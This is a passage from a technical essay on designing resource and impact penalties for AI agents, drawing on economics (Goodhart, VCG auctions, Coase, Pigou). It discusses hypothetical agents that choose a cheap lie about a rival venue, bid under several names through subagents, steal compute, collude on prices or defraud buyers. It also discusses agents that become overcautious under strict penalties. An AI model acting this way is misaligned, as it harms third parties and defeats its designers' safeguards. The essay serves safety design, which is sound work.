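Estimates of r differ a lot, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's latest estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), is that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. For example, answering a question from a hard science exam at 75% accuracy cost about $0.30 with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, less than 18 months later. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows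 to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Epoch AI's rougher estimate from February, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), was 5- to 10-fold a year.

Those are prices, so they also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. A charge per operation would weaken more slowly than a charge per dollar, because cheaper chips don't reduce the number of operations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, but it attributes only about 3-fold to better algorithms, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A charge per token would differ from both. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, according to Epoch AI, but the two models had different prices per token.

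Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly half each year. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes that rate by 0.49 log points, so such estimates depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

When μ is 0.001 points per dollar, the limit is $1,000. For later years, the table gives today's cost of the work that $1,000 would buy then. When the charge is per operation, the limit is the amount of computing that $1,000 buys today.

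| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $2,100 | $4,300 | $8,900 |
| 3-fold (charge per operation) | $3,000 | $9,000 | $27,000 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $13,000 | $169,000 | $2.2 million |

The last figure assumes that the fall never slows. If it slows to 4.7-fold in the third year, the limit covers about $800,000 of today's work, which is still 800 times what the designer intended.

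Cheaper computing weakens a spending limit especially for plans that need little besides computing. An agent with a ready audience could persuade 1,000 voters for $1,000. If conversations became 13 times cheaper over the next year, it could then persuade 13,000 for the same amount, provided the audience was large enough. An agent that had to buy people's attention would gain much less.

The designer could multiply the price of compute by r every year and leave the price of posters alone. But after three years, the right multiple would be about 9 at Zhu's rate and about 2,200 at Roodman and Bye's. The limit would still loosen if the designer chose too small a multiple, and the agent would start refusing ordinary work if the multiple were too large.

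The agent's typical bill may not fall, though. Zhu finds that the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens per task, which outweighed the lower price per token. People can pay the same amount for more thorough work, so an operator who watches only the average bill could easily miss that the agent can now do a lot more under the same penalty.

### Goodhart's law

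A correlation between resource use and disturbance would not show that a resource penalty works, even if someone collected the missing data and found the correlation across thousands of runs of the same task. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. This is known as Goodhart's law and is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

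A correlation between resource use and impact describes the plans that people or agents ordinarily choose. A planning agent with a resource penalty looks for the plan with the lowest penalty. That may be a plan hardly anyone has ever chosen, in which case the correlation contains almost no information about it.

There is also reason to expect problems with the cheapest plans in particular. If a job normally costs $300 in materials and labour and one plan does it for $1, the agent may have had a clever idea, but often the plan uses other people's money, trust or time, as the false warning does.

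### A hundred plans

Suppose an agent has 100 plans that would do a job equally well. In 95 of them, impact rises with cost. The first costs $10 and has an impact of 1, the second costs $20 and has an impact of 2, and so on up to $950 and 95. The other five cost $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5, and each has an impact of 500.

| | Cost | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 95 ordinary plans | $480 | 48 |
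| Average of all 100 plans | $456 | 71 |
| Cheapest ordinary plan | $10 | 1 |
| Cheapest of all 100 plans | $1 | 500 |

If the people who used to do this job never chose any of the five harmful plans, because they didn't think of them or had scruples, cost and impact are perfectly correlated in the records. Even across all 100 plans, the rank correlation is 0.71, which most researchers would call strong. Yet an agent that minimizes cost picks the $1 plan, which has seven times the average impact. Picking at random would select a harmful plan only 5% of the time.

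As with the false warning, changing μ doesn't help. Blocking four of the five harmful plans doesn't help either, because the agent then takes the fifth.

A less capable agent might not find all the plans. Suppose it thinks of a random selection of them and takes the cheapest:

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a harmful plan | Average impact when it doesn't | Average impact overall |
|---|---|---|---|
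| 1 | 5% | 48 | 71 |
| 10 | 42% | 9 | 213 |
| 50 | 97% | 2 | 486 |
| 100 | 100% | n/a | 500 |

Test results for the agent that considers ten plans could easily mislead its developer. In 58% of jobs the agent avoids the harmful plans, and its average impact in those jobs is 9, compared with 48 for the ordinary plans as a whole. A small set of tests might include only such jobs, which would make the resource penalty look very effective. If the developer then improved the agent's ability to search, the results would get worse even though the penalty, the meter and the task had not changed.

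Goodhart's law also applies to impact penalties. With an accurate impact measure, the agent would choose the $10 plan. But if the measure mistakenly gave one of the harmful plans a score of 0, perhaps because the agent's forecast was wrong or the auxiliary goals didn't cover the damage, the agent would choose that plan. Better forecasts or a longer list of goals might remove some of AUP's mistakes, but even a perfectly accurate resource meter would give the five harmful plans the lowest totals.

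The five harmful plans are an assumption, and nobody knows how common such plans are in real jobs. An agent with few tools and no contact with people may have no such plans. In that case, the agent that minimizes cost also picks the $10 plan, and the resource penalty does as well as a perfect impact penalty would.

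## Market prices as a measure of cost to others

The five harmful plans among the hundred were the cheapest at the prices the agent paid, but they would have been the most expensive if those prices had covered every loss to other people. Market prices do cover some of these losses. When a market is competitive and a purchase is small, the price is close to the resource's opportunity cost, which is its value in its best alternative use. A designer who uses market prices for the w's in C(p) therefore gets a rough measure of what other people go without, at least for things that people buy and sell.

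### Why a price tracks what others give up

Suppose processors rent for $2 an hour and an agent rents one more hour. The extra demand raises the price slightly, and either another customer gives up an hour or a supplier switches on a spare processor. The customer must have valued the hour at almost exactly $2, because she would have kept it if she valued it more and wouldn't have been renting it if she valued it less. The spare processor must cost about $2 an hour to run, because the supplier would already have been renting it out if it cost less. In both cases, the agent has taken something worth about $2 to somebody else.

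*On Measuring the Social Opportunity Cost of Labour* recounts that in 1971 the economist Arnold Harberger asked his colleagues to adopt this reasoning as a convention, in what he called "an open letter to the profession". He proposed that the competitive demand price of a unit measures its value to the buyer and the competitive supply price measures its value to the supplier. His third postulate, as restated in *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects* (Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger, 2011), is that analysts should add up gains and losses without regard to who gets them.

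Market prices appeal to designers because the agent has to know very little to use them. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the example of tin becoming scarcer because somebody finds a valuable new use for it or a source of supply disappears. Other users of tin don't need to know which of these happened, or where. They see a higher price and use less. Hayek described such a price as a numerical index that summarizes how much a resource matters for everything else people are trying to do.

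To calculate C⁺, the charge that included other people's spending, the designer had to forecast what everyone else would do. The designer doesn't need that forecast when using the market price of a processor-hour, because other customers' bids already reflect what the hour is worth to them. Unlike a fixed weight per hour, a market price also rises when a resource becomes scarce.

Taxes and subsidies distort the measure, but usually not by much. Jenkins and colleagues take a good that costs its suppliers $90 and carries a 15% sales tax, so that buyers pay $103.50. If three-quarters of a purchase comes from extra production and a quarter from other buyers going without, the cost to society per unit is

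0.75 × $90 + 0.25 × $103.50 ≈ $93.38

The agent's receipts would overstate the cost to others by about 11%, because part of the price is tax revenue that the government can spend on something else. A subsidy makes the price understate the cost. In one example, a good that sells for $90 is worth $110. These errors are tiny compared with the gap between the cost of the false warning and its impact.

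### A purchase that moves the price

Hayek said that such indices are enough "in any small change". An invented market shows what happens in a large one. Suppose a region has exactly 1,000,000 GPU-hours for rent this month, a GPU being the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Other users take all of them at $2.00 each. An agent then rents 300,000. Supply can't grow, so the price has to rise until the other users want only 700,000 hours. Let their demand be linear:

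price = 7 − 5q

where q is the number of hours they take, in millions. At q = 1 the price is $2.00, and at q = 0.7 it is $3.50.

The uses that people give up range in value from $2.00 to $3.50 an hour, with an average of $2.75. There are now three candidates for the cost of the agent's purchase:

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Old price | 300,000 × $2.00 | $600,000 |
| Value of the displaced uses | 300,000 × $2.75 | $825,000 |
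| What the agent pays | 300,000 × $3.50 | $1,050,000 |

The old price is 27% too low and the payment is 27% too high. Jenkins and colleagues show that when supply and demand are linear, the right price per unit is the average of the old and new prices.

Both errors shrink with the size of the purchase. An agent that rented 1,000 hours would raise the price by half a cent. It would displace uses worth $2,002.50 and pay $2,005. An agent whose penalty limits it to $1,000 would barely register in this market, so a strict resource penalty tends to keep an agent in the range where prices work well. (It could still move a small market, such as the town's supply of babysitters on the night of the show.)

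### Who gains and who loses

The $825,000 is a real loss, because some research runs and film renderings no longer happen. The $1,050,000 is a transfer. The agent's employer has less money and the sellers have more, but nobody goes without a chip because of the payment itself. The effects on other people are as follows:

| Group | What happens | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Users, on the 300,000 hours they give up | Lose uses worth $825,000 but save $600,000 | −$225,000 |
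| Users, on the 700,000 hours they keep | Pay $1.50 more for each | −$1,050,000 |
| Sellers | Take in $3.5 million instead of $2 million | +$1,500,000 |
| Everyone except the agent | | +$225,000 |

Other people end up $225,000 better off in total, but all the gains go to the sellers, and every user of the chips is worse off.

Which of these figures is most useful depends on what the designer wants to measure. A designer who wants to know what the agent's use of the chips costs everyone else needs the $825,000 figure. The total of +$225,000 combines that cost with the money the agent paid, so an objective based on it would reward the agent for cornering the market, as long as it overpaid. A designer who worries about disruption may care most about the $1,275,000 that users lose altogether, since a chip owner's profits don't compensate a laboratory that has to cancel its experiments.

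### Charging exactly the loss

In 1961, the economist William Vickrey proposed an auction in which the winner of a single item pays the second-highest bid. If the winner bids 10 and the highest losing bid is 8, the winner pays 8, which is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it. Economists later combined this with work by Clarke and Groves into a general rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. Ausubel and Milgrom describe the rule as follows in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*.

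Each bidder m reports a function vₘ, which gives the value to that bidder of any amount it might receive. The auctioneer finds the allocation x* with the highest total reported value. Let αₙ be the highest total that the other bidders could reach if bidder n got nothing. Bidder n then pays

pₙ = αₙ − (sum over all other bidders m of vₘ(x*ₘ))

In words, bidder n pays what the others could have had without it, minus what they get with it.

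In the GPU market, suppose the agent values each of its 300,000 hours at more than $3.50 and has no use for any more. The total value of q million hours to the other users is the area under their demand line, which is 7q − 2.5q² million dollars. So

- without the agent, they take 1 million hours, worth 7 − 2.5 = $4.5 million
- with the agent, they take 0.7 million hours, worth 4.9 − 1.225 = $3.675 million

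The difference is $825,000, exactly the value of the displaced uses.

Bidders also have no reason to lie. Bidder n's gain from the auction is its own value minus its payment:

vₙ(xₙ) − pₙ = [vₙ(xₙ) + (sum of the others' values)] − αₙ

Bidder n's report cannot change αₙ, so even a completely selfish bidder does best when the sum in brackets, the total value to everybody, is as large as possible. The auctioneer maximizes that sum when n reports its true values.

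A designer could use the VCG amount in an agent's resource penalty even if the seller charges everyone the ordinary price. If demand is roughly linear, the designer can calculate that amount from the price log alone, by multiplying the quantity bought by the average of the prices before and after the purchase, which gives the same $825,000.

The rule has a serious weakness when bidders act together. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine two broadcasting licences and three bidders. The first bidder wants only the pair and values it at $2 billion. The other two each value a single licence at $2 billion, so they win one each. Neither pays anything, because if one of them had stayed away, the remaining bidders could still have got only $2 billion of value, which the other winner gets anyway. But if both had stayed away, the first bidder would have got $2 billion of value, so the rule charges nothing for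 a loss that the two winners cause jointly.

One bidder can exploit this by using two names. Suppose it values each licence at $0.5 billion but bids $2 billion under each name. It wins both for nothing, while the bidder who valued the pair twice as highly gets neither. An agent with subagents could do the same, unless the auctioneer treated them as one bidder and charged $2 billion. The trick fails in the GPU market. If the agent posed as a thousand customers who wanted 300 hours each, each would pay nearly $3.50 an hour, and the total would rise to almost $1,050,000. Ausubel and Milgrom find that these problems arise only when some bidder wants goods as a package rather than as substitutes.

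The charge also depends on what the other bidders declare. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), which applies the rule to electricity, notes that the payment equals the true loss only if bids are truthful. Language models may not bid truthfully. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) finds that whether they do so in a VCG auction depends on the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the proof of truthfulness assumes each bidder has one fixed set of values, whereas a language model's preferences can change with the wording of its prompt.

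### Other people's values or the agent's own abilities

VCG and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both subtract one attainable value from another. But AUP measures how well the agent could achieve a list of invented goals, while VCG measures how well other people can achieve their actual goals.

AUP hardly penalizes a robot with a large battery for using one unit of energy. A VCG mechanism charges the robot what that unit was worth to the next person who wanted it, regardless of how much energy the robot has left.

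Prices measure scarcity better than AUP does, but they are worse at measuring power. Suppose an agent takes over an abandoned data centre that nobody else wants. The VCG charge is zero, because no other bidder loses anything. AUP registers a large gain in the agent's abilities, which is the correct result if the concern is that the agent will misuse them later. The price of a data centre in normal use includes what its buyers expect to earn from it, but not what third parties might lose if a particular buyer turned out to be dangerous.

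VCG also needs other people's bids, but people rarely bid for most of what they care about. AUP can run without any bids.

### Losses without a price

In an example from Friedman's *Implications of Coase for Law*, a steel producer pays for iron ore and coal but also uses the air, for which it pays nothing. The smoke it releases is an externality, an effect on other people that the price of steel leaves out. The economist Arthur Pigou analysed this gap between private and social costs. The standard remedy economists drew from his work is a tax equal to the damage.

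Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that prices could sometimes reflect costs to others without a tax. In his example, a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would offer him up to $3 not to keep the steer, so keeping it still costs him the $3 he could have received.

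This depends on bargaining being free, and Coase stressed that it isn't. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Most harms are far from the ideal of free bargaining, as the theatre agent's $1 lie shows. If bargaining were free, the rival venue would have offered up to $10,000 to stop the warning, and the agent would have given up that money by spreading it. In reality, the rival hears about the warning on Saturday with everyone else. Even if bargaining were free, a meter on the agent's spending would still read $1, because it doesn't record offers that the agent turns down.

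Coase also doubted that the tax should equal the damage. *The Problem of Social Cost* describes a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. A filter would cost $90, but the neighbours could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A $100 tax makes the factory install the filter, which costs $50 more than the neighbours' solution. The ideal tax would depend on the loss that remained after everyone had adjusted in the cheapest way, and Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect the data to calculate it. A designer who tried to price an agent's disturbances one at a time would need the same data.

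Many things people can lose have no market price. Coase's list includes a view, quiet and clean air, and one could add trust, attention and the freedom to make up one's mind without manipulation. Because these are unpriced, persuasion can have a large impact at little measured cost.

A monopoly's prices can far overstate the loss to others. If a software company charges $500 for a licence and supplying an extra copy costs it nothing, the agent's purchase deprives nobody of anything. The whole $500 is a transfer to the company, but a resource penalty counts it the same as $500 spent on fuel.

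Theft and fraud make an agent's measured cost far too low. The argument that price equals value assumes that sellers part with things willingly and know what they are selling. If the agent had stolen the 300,000 GPU-hours by hacking instead of renting them, it would have paid nothing, but other users would still have lost uses worth $825,000. Similarly, if an agent persuades the owner of a $50,000 painting that it is a copy and buys it for $200, the measured cost is $200.

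Even undistorted prices depend on how much money people have. A clinic that can afford $1.90 for an hour of computing loses it to an advertiser who can afford $2.10, although the clinic might have done much more good with it. If an agent outbids the clinic, the charge for displacing the clinic is $1.90. This follows from Harberger's rule that a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. Jenkins and colleagues mention that analysts can give extra weight to the needs of the poor, but somebody has to choose the weights.

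Prices are least reliable as a measure of harm for the changes that designers fear most. If the agent rented all 1,000,000 hours, the formula would put the loss at $4.5 million. That figure assumes that the demand line stays straight up to $7, far from any price anyone has paid, and that the last users to give up their chips aren't running a hospital or a power grid. Nobody can bid more than they have or can borrow, so no bid could measure the loss of the bidder's own life. And an agent that first bankrupted the other users could rent the same chips for less, because the damage it had already done would keep those users from bidding.

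### When agents set the prices

If AI agents do much of the buying and selling, prices will depend partly on how they trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes "sandbox economies", linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another too fast for people to supervise. It proposes auctions for shared resources such as computing power, access to data and priority in a queue.

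Their design addresses the clinic's problem. Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency for their agent to bid with. A good outcome passes Dworkin's envy test, in which no user would prefer another's bundle of resources and leftover currency to their own. A high price in such a market would reflect how much people wanted something rather than how rich they were, so it would measure loss better than a price in dollars.

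Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make the auction fair if some people's agents bid more skilfully. People without agents don't bid at all, so a price set this way would count their losses as zero. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of sudden collapses like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made share prices plunge. In such a crash, a price reflects how trading programs are reacting to one another more than what anyone is giving up.

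Experiments with language models give more reason for doubt. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language model agents traded in a double auction, where both buyers and sellers propose prices. Such markets usually settle near the competitive price when the traders are human. Markets of language models weren't guaranteed to do so, and they performed worse than human markets.

Agents acting as sellers often keep prices high without being told to. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that two patient agents settle at prices about 22% above the competitive benchmark, and that the reasons they give emphasize avoiding price wars. The markup was 36% with three such agents but 3% with five. Pairing a language model with a different kind of learning algorithm also kept the agents from sustaining high prices, so real markets with many different sellers may be less vulnerable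 to this behavior.

In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of sellers running GPT-6-Luna traded in five simulated markets, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.93. Both sellers settled into a band around the monopoly price in three of the markets and stayed above it in the other two. An agent that bought at $1.93 would pay 31% more than the competitive price. The sample is tiny. However, overstating a cost by 31% is a modest error compared with leaving a harm out altogether.

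A price that moves for reasons unrelated to scarcity is more worrying. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that small changes in the wording of instructions to GPT-4 pricing agents raised or lowered prices. A tin user who saw such a price change would economize, or stop economizing, for no good reason.

Market prices can also fail to reveal fraud. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated sellers who, like car mechanics, know better than their customers what the customers need. When the selling agents were self-interested or had no stated objective, the rate of fraud often approached 100%. Yet prices were frequently lower than in comparable human markets, and customers usually came out ahead overall.

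### Adding the missing prices

Several recent proposals would correct the prices agents pay. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests charging agents for actions that use disproportionate amounts of computing, pollute shared information or add to systemic risk. If the market added these charges to an agent's bill, a penalty on spending would cover them without any change to its objective.

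Their example is a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with repetitive summaries makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Under their scheme, software would compare each new entry with the existing ones, then charge a high fee for an entry that was 95% redundant and a low fee for a new, verifiable fact. They also suggest tiny taxes on each interaction between agents to discourage spam and brute-force haggling.

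The fee is an impact measure for one kind of harm, and like other impact measures it can discourage useful actions. A backup, for example, is entirely redundant, so an agent charged the fee for keeping one would have a new reason to skip it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes useful, and that a broader version of the fee would need a separate way to estimate the value of information for each problem.

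Taxes on computing itself are easier to collect. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists taxes on data centres' electricity, on carbon emissions and on the number of operations a company runs, and a "token tax" on model-generated text sold to users. An electricity tax could bring the price of power closer to its full cost. But none of these taxes depends on what an agent does with the computing.

*Institutional AI* (2026) would charge for the harmful act itself. It subtracts a sanction from an agent's payoff,

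uᴵ(a) = u(a) − S(a)

where S is meant to equal the harm that action a does to everyone else. This has the same form as an impact penalty, except that an institution outside the agent sets S. If S is too small, part of the harm stays unpriced, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* observes of any such tax. The institution also has to find out what the agent did, and a sanction after the event works only if the agent expects it.

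Insurance could put a price on rare disasters in advance, because a premium reflects both the chance of a loss and its size. An agent that had to buy insurance before working on a live database would pay more for a reckless plan than for a careful one, provided the insurer could tell them apart. However, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic side effects of very advanced systems, in which case the agent's costs would not include a premium for those harms.

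## Counting the same resource twice

Neither prices nor impact estimates cover everything a designer might worry about, so it is natural to put both penalties in the objective:

U(p) = u(p) − μC(p) − λI(p)

But if I(p) comes from attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in what the agent could achieve, it already penalizes resource use. A dollar the agent has spent can't help with any auxiliary goal, so spending it raises both I(p) and C(p).

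### The price of a dollar

Suppose that every dollar the agent gains or loses changes its measured attainable utility by k. This assumes linearity, meaning that k is the same for the first dollar as for the thousandth and the effects of separate dollars add up. It also assumes that the agent couldn't earn the same dollar just as easily one step later, because then the penalty for earning it now would be less than λk. The resource penalty here applies to consumption.

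An agent that spends a dollar from its endowment loses μ points to the resource penalty and λk to the impact penalty, for a total of μ + λk. If it has to earn the dollar first, the total is μ + 2λk under the original AUP, which uses absolute values and so penalizes both the gain and the loss. The later version penalizes only increases, so the total falls to μ + λk, with λk for acquiring the dollar and μ for spending it.

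With μ = 0.001, λ = 0.25 and k = 0.002 (all invented), the sums for $100 are:

| | Resource penalty | Impact penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend from the endowment, absolute-value AUP | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Earn and then spend, absolute-value AUP | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Spend from the endowment, increase-only AUP | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Earn and then spend, increase-only AUP | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

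If the resource penalty applied to acquisition, the total in the last row would be the same, but both penalties would then apply to earning the money and neither to using it.

The overlap also reduces the agent's budget. If the task is worth at most 1 point, the resource penalty alone limits spending to $1,000, and the impact penalty alone limits it to $2,000. Together they limit it to 1/(μ + λk), or about $667. Under absolute-value AUP, the limit is $500 for money the agent has to earn first, so the agent has a reason to spend its endowment before earning anything.

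These formulas work only for small purchases, because k shrinks as the agent gets richer. At 0.002 per dollar, the theatre agent's $50,000 credit line by itself would have an impact of 100, but the whole plan scored 60.

### Splitting a purchase into steps

The second λk is deliberate, even though an agent that earns $100 and spends it ends up with the balance it started with. TurnTrout scored each action separately so that an agent couldn't cancel an earlier penalty by undoing its own work, as one agent did when it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Every penalty is an absolute value, so a further action can never lower the sum.

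As a consequence, the penalty depends on how finely the designer divides a plan into actions. Let x, y and z be the attainable utility of one goal before, halfway through and after some piece of work. By the triangle inequality,

|x − z| ≤ |x − y| + |y − z|

so splitting one action into two never reduces the penalty. It increases the penalty whenever attainable utility moves one way and then comes back. TurnTrout notes that measuring impact in paperclips doesn't remove the effect, because making the reference paperclip remains a single action however finely the designer divides everything else.

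Suppose the theatre agent earns $100 by hiring out some stage lights for a day and spends the money on posters. The table includes only the impact from changes in the agent's bank balance.

| How the designer divides the purchase | Changes in balance | Impact from money |
|---|---|---|
| One action | none | 0 |
| Earn, then pay | +$100, −$100 | 0.4 |
| Earn, pay a deposit, get it back, then pay in full | +$100, −$50, +$50, −$100 | 0.6 |

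Paying the printer in four instalments of $25 would not increase the total penalty, because the balance would fall each time and the four penalties would add up to the penalty for a single $100 payment. The total increases only when the balance reverses direction.

As long as a consumption meter subtracts the refund, it reads $100 in every row, so the resource penalty stays at 0.10 while the impact penalty rises from 0 to 0.10 to 0.15. Software agents often buy things through a series of small calls that reserve funds, authorize a payment and reverse part of it. If a designer chose λ by testing an agent with coarse actions, the agent might hardly buy anything once its actions are finer. An agent that can choose how to group its actions also has a reason to pack a whole purchase into one command, as it would under a penalty on tool calls.

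Some people suggested to TurnTrout that the penalty shouldn't depend on the size of the steps, and he left the question open. One could come closer to this by penalizing only the overall difference made by the whole plan. But the agent would then be dynamically inconsistent, so it might judge a plan differently later than it does now. In the poster example, earning and spending $100 would at first seem to have no impact. Once the agent had the $100, a new comparison would assign an impact of 0.2 to spending it, and the agent might decide to keep the money.

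### When the overlap matters

For plans that draw on the endowment, impact has two parts:

I(p) = kC(p) + E(p)

where E(p) is whatever impact doesn't come from the agent's spending. Substituting this into the combined objective gives

U(p) = u(p) − (μ + λk)C(p) − λE(p)

If E(p) is zero for every plan, the double count is harmless. Each dollar spent is penalized more heavily, but the ranking of equally successful plans doesn't change, and the cheapest still comes first. This is equivalent to using the impact penalty alone with a strength of λ + μ/k, which is 0.75 with the numbers above. If the agent turns out too timid, the designer can lower either penalty.

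A similar double entry occurs in public finance. The UK government's *Green Book 2026*, its guide to appraising public spending, lets analysts enter a transfer such as a grant as both a cost to the payer and a benefit to the recipient. The two entries cancel in the net total, but they can push the ratio of benefits to costs towards one. For example, a scheme with benefits of £300 million and costs of £100 million has a net benefit of £200 million and a ratio of 3. Adding a £200 million grant to both sides leaves the net benefit unchanged but cuts the ratio to 1.67. The extra entries can therefore change how schemes rank by ratio, but not how they rank by net benefit.

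Double counting distorts an agent's choices when its plans differ in E(p). If the impact measure is right, a dollar should count for k units of other impact. Under the combined objective it counts for k + μ/λ units, so the agent becomes too willing to cause harm in order to save money.

Suppose the theatre agent has only two plans, the posters (A, $300, impact 2) and the false warning about a rival (C, $1, impact 40). Filling the theatre is worth 1 point, and either plan would do it.

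| μ | λ | Total penalty for A | Total penalty for C | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | posters |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.401 | posters |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.402 | false warning |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.802 | posters |
| 0.004 | 0.03 | 1.26 | 1.204 | neither |

With λ at 0.01, the impact penalty alone is enough to make the agent choose posters. Adding a resource penalty of 0.002 per dollar, perhaps as an extra precaution, makes it lie. The switch happens when 300μ + 2λ exceeds μ + 40λ, or

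μ/λ > 38/299 ≈ 0.127

If λ is above 0.025, the agent won't tell the lie, whatever μ is, because the penalty for 40 units of impact is then greater than the value of a full house. In that range, setting μ too high only leaves the theatre empty.

Only a badly chosen μ produces the lie. Each dollar counts exactly twice when μ equals λk, which is 0.00002 when λ is 0.01. The μ in the third row is a hundred times that. But counting each dollar exactly twice can still change closer decisions. Suppose the agent could pay $100 for stewards to keep the queue out of the neighbours' gardens, which would prevent 0.3 units of impact. With λ at 0.25 and no resource penalty, the agent loses 0.05 points for the spending but avoids losing 0.075 for the impact, so it hires the stewards. When each dollar counts twice, it loses 0.10 points for the spending, so it doesn't hire them.

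The overlap also reduces the safety margin for lowering λ. TurnTrout's example required a tenfold gap between the penalties for catastrophic and reasonable plans. The false warning scores 20 times as much as the posters on impact alone. An exact double count reduces this ratio to about 15, and it drops below ten once μ/λ exceeds 0.0067. The agent doesn't start to prefer the false warning until μ/λ reaches 0.127, so a designer could lose half the margin without seeing any change in the agent's choice between the two plans.

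### Removing the overlap

People who appraise roads and regulations have to avoid the same mistake. Prospect, a British magazine, gives the example of a new railway whose promoters claim one benefit for faster journeys and another for the rise in land values near the station. Land there is worth more because the journeys are faster, so they can claim only one of the two. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) traces double counting to two causes in its guidelines for economic analysis. Different valuation methods can cover some of the same benefits, and analysts can define outcomes that overlap, such as avoided heart attacks and avoided emergency room visits. A dollar total and an AUP score measure some of the same loss in different ways.

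The most direct remedy is to subtract the resource part from the impact estimate, replacing I(p) with I(p) − kC(p). The US Department of Transportation (2024) does something like this when it leaves drivers' wages out of the operating costs of trucks, because its value for travel time already includes them. An accountant can find the wages on a separate line. In AUP, the effect of a dollar is spread across the attainable utility of every goal, so the designer has to estimate k. If the estimate is k′, the price of a dollar becomes

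μ + λ(k − k′)

With the numbers from the $100 calculations, this turns negative when k′ is above 0.006, so a designer who overestimated k more than threefold would reward the agent for wasting money.

The designer should also subtract from the impact estimate only the resource use that the consumption meter already counts. Subtracting every effect of resources on attainable utility would remove the credit line from the estimate, and the meter would not count it either, because it records only the $200 that the agent spent.

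Another remedy is to apply only the larger of μC(p) and λI(p). The Department of Transportation has a comparable rule for crosswalks, under which an applicant can count either the reduction in pedestrian crashes or a standard value for the crossing, but not both for the same work. With this rule, an agent that has already incurred a resource penalty can cause some impact without any further penalty. If μ is 0.001 and λ is 0.25, an agent that spends $500 has a resource penalty of 0.5 and can then cause up to 2 units of impact before the penalty rises. TurnTrout found the same problem when taking the larger of two AUP penalties, one for immediate effects and one for long-term effects. He proposed halving the agent's impact budget, which works because the larger of two numbers is always at least half their sum. Here the designer would double both μ and λ, and the agent would then refuse some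 harmless plans.

Penalizing only increases avoids counting money twice, once when the agent earns it and again when the agent spends it. A serious drawback is that it also leaves unpenalized any harm that gains the agent nothing, such as the escaped virus in Krakovna's objection.

The designer could also turn one of the measures into a limit. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which explains how to score options against several criteria, advises analysts to keep cost out of the weighted score and assess it separately. It also lets them set an absolute minimum on a criterion and discard options that fall short before adding up the scores. An agent could likewise discard every plan that costs more than $1,000 and choose among the rest by u(p) − λI(p).

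The table applies three of these remedies to the case where adding the penalties led to the lie, with μ = 0.002, λ = 0.01 and k = 0.002.

| Method | Penalty for A | Penalty for C | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both penalties | 0.620 | 0.402 | false warning |
| Subtract the resource part from impact | 0.614 | 0.402 | false warning |
| Take the larger penalty | 0.600 | 0.400 | false warning |
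| Limit spending to $1,000, then penalize impact | 0.020 | 0.400 | posters |

Subtraction fails here because it removes only the 0.006 that the impact penalty includes for the $300 and leaves the 0.6 that the resource penalty adds for the same money. Taking the larger penalty also keeps the 0.6. The spending limit works because cost no longer affects the choice between plans that are within budget.

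A spending limit can be set too low. At $200, it would exclude the posters and leave the agent with only the lie. The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to set such ranges more tightly than they need to. The agent also has little reason to save money below the limit, because spending adds only a small amount to the impact penalty. The designer could instead limit impact to 5 units and let the agent minimize cost, which would rule out the lie and select the posters. This is safer if the impact estimate is good, but an agent that underestimated the impact of a cheap lie would choose the lie.

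The guide also states that a weighted sum makes sense only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. An answer of "it depends" to a question about the trade-off is a warning sign. The theatre's owner might spend another $100 on posters to fill ten more seats, but refuse to spend anything to fill them with a lie. If so, no choice of μ and λ will fully express what the owner wants.

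### Keeping both on purpose

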